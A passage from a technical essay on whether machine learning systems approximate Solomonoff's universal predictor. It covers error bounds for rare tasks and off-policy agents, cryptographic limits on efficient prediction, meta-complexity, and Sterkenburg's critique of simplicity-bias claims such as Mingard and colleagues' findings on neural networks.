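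One remedy is to train more on the rare tasks that matter. Suppose a family of environments has a total weight w of 2⁻²⁰ and η is 0.01. Li and Teng's theorem then gives a bound of about 7,900 on the extra error, averaged over the family and compared with a mixture of that family alone. If we retrain with one per cent of the sequences drawn from the family and again reach η = 0.01, the bound falls to about 8.9. Another remedy is to minimise the average of the square of each sequence's loss. This replaces η/w in the bound with its square root, where η is now the excess in the new score, but adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

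### Rare tasks and rare actions

An agent's actions determine which predictions it needs. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's analysis to a predictor that learns from one policy's experience and then makes predictions for an agent that follows a different policy. Let κ be the largest ratio of how often the new policy reaches a situation to how often the training policy did. If the agent always takes an action that the training policy took one time in a hundred, κ is 100.

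Suwandi proves that the excess error can be of order κ·η·2^K(μ). In the proof, both policies take the same action until a rare prefix has appeared. After that, the agent always takes a second action, while the training policy makes a single random draw that selects the second action with some small probability. If the prefix has probability 2⁻¹⁰ and the draw selects the second action one time in a hundred, both happen in about one training run in 100,000. A budget of η = 0.01 then allows 1,024 spoiled predictions instead of 10.

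The two kinds of rarity do not always multiply, because a task's rarity matters only to the extent that the agent's observations have already identified the task. If all environments in the class have behaved alike up to the moment of a prediction, κ·η limits the predictor's error there, however small the true environment's weight. The order of events matters less. If an agent takes a rare action first, then learns which task it faces, and only then needs the prediction that training neglected, the two small probabilities still multiply.

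Prediction errors also affect planning, because an agent that maximises predicted reward tends to choose actions whose results its model overestimates. Suppose the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent finds the best policy according to ρ. If κ covers both that policy and the best policy under the exact mixture, the agent's expected reward under the mixture is at most √(2 ln 2 · κ · η) below the best possible. With η = 0.01, this bound is 0.12 when κ is 1, but when κ is 100 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. For agents that may meet situations entirely absent from training, Suwandi gives another bound that adds the probability of reaching a poorly covered situation.

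Neither paper's results can hold for a real network on endless data from the universal mixture. Suwandi notes that no computable predictor can keep a finite η at every length. If one did, its total error would be finite in every computable environment, and Putnam's argument rules that out. The bounds are relevant to real networks only for sequences of limited length or for narrower mixtures.

### Prediction with limited time

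For each computable predictor, Putnam constructs a sequence that it fails to predict. That sequence usually takes longer to compute than the predictor's forecasts. Cryptography suggests a much stronger limit, in which every fast predictor fails in the same fast environment.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though much of cryptography depends on them. If they do, there are also pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length.)

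Suppose an environment draws a seed of 256 random bits and uses a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator, whose program is 1,000 bits long, to print a million bits. For any seed, some program of about 1,256 bits prints the whole string, so the universal predictor M loses at most about 1,256 bits. An efficient predictor loses nearly a million on average. No predictor can average less than one bit of loss per step on coin tosses, so if an efficient predictor did noticeably better on the generator's output, we could use it to distinguish that output from coin tosses, which the generator's security rules out. More data or a larger network would not help as long as the predictor stayed efficient. The exact Bayesian method tests all 2²⁵⁶ seeds. For any one seed there is a fast predictor with that seed built in, but no efficient predictor works for most seeds.

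*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys what would make efficient prediction possible. It considers a string's time-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a given number of steps. Unlike K, this can be computed by running every short program for that many steps, but doing so takes exponential time. Meta-complexity is the study of how hard such quantities are to compute.

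The survey describes how efficient algorithms for recognising strings of low complexity can be turned into efficient learning algorithms. For sequence prediction, the method is a time-bounded version of Solomonoff induction that uses estimates of time-bounded complexity in place of the uncomputable original. Roughly, it assigns higher probability to continuations that keep the whole string compressible. For ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, the complexity of two strings together is close to that of the first plus that of the second given the first, which helps turn estimates for whole strings into predictions of continuations. Goldberg and colleagues note that this relation does not hold in general under a time limit, so the conversion is not automatic.

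An efficient estimator of time-bounded complexity would also break every pseudorandom generator. The million bits in the example have a time-bounded complexity of about 1,256, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have one close to a million, so the estimator could tell them apart. So if one-way functions exist, there is no such estimator and no efficient predictor for all efficiently generated data. Goldberg and colleagues add that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. Networks that predict text well are not evidence against the cryptographic limit, because the patterns in ordinary text are not hidden the way they are in a generator's output.

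Learning can still save a lot of time on problems like those already solved. According to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, a universal search that tries candidate solutions in order of probability needs about 2^ℓ · T steps, where ℓ is the compressed length of the solution in bits and T is the time the solution takes to run. If a learner notices that a piece of code recurs in past solutions and gives it a short name, later solutions that use it compress to fewer bits. Reducing ℓ from 40 bits to 20 makes the search about a million times faster.

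### Does the description explain anything?

Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to some version of M, because we can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within the chosen limits on time and program length, and leaves every other program for later. Even a predictor that always answers 1/2 qualifies. The claim that machine learning is approaching Solomonoff induction therefore rules nothing out, because it would be equally true of any other computable method.

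A preference for simple hypotheses does not by itself make a system a universal predictor, since every predictor prefers hypotheses that are simple in some code. Solomonoff's name is also sometimes attached to methods that are not universal. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) had a language model suggest six rules for each of a set of small grid puzzles, then multiplied each rule's accuracy by a simplicity score. The score falls linearly from 1 for the shortest rule to 0 for the longest, so the longest rule gets no weight, whereas M gives every program some weight. They acknowledge that their method is not universal.

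Sterkenburg's test case is a more careful paper by Chris Mingard and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which appeared in a journal in 2025. It concerns networks that learn functions from several yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no answer. With seven inputs, there are 128 combinations and so 2¹²⁸ such functions. The researchers set a network's parameters at random, without training, and recorded which function resulted. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the minus its complexity, as measured by Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression algorithm. The result depended little on how they drew the random parameters.

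Mingard and colleagues suggest that this bias helps explain why networks generalise well, since real data are often simple in a similar way. They also note a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction and propose looking further into the arguments that it is optimal. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting and possibly important. But he sees no use in treating this prior as a stand-in for "the" universal one, because M's guarantees come from dominating all computable environments, and no computable prior does that. The prior is a particular bias that suits some data and not others, and the next task is to find out which data it suits.

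The strongest reply to the charge that the claim is empty is that its better versions state their bias and could have turned out false. Mingard and colleagues used a standard compression algorithm, not a machine designed to fit the network, and the random networks might have shown no such pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues fixed a programming language and limits on the programs before training anything. Once the training sources are fixed, the log-loss argument determines a single predictor, and experiments can check whether a network matches it. The networks trained on changing coins matched both its prior and its forecasts, but the language models in Falck and colleagues' study failed a weaker test.

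This reply works, but it doesn't justify calling a real learning system a universal predictor. In each case the explanation relies on a stated prior and a measured distance from the ideal, and it would work just as well with a narrow prior. The link to M adds a result about what training would produce if all the limits rose together, but it doesn't yet show which finite limits are good enough.

The description is weakest for large language models, the systems people most often want to apply it to. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a "task" is hard to define in internet text, so nobody can write down the mixture that such a model is supposed to match. When a model succeeds on a new problem, they cannot yet say whether the training data covered problems of that kind or the network's design led it to generalise beyond that data.
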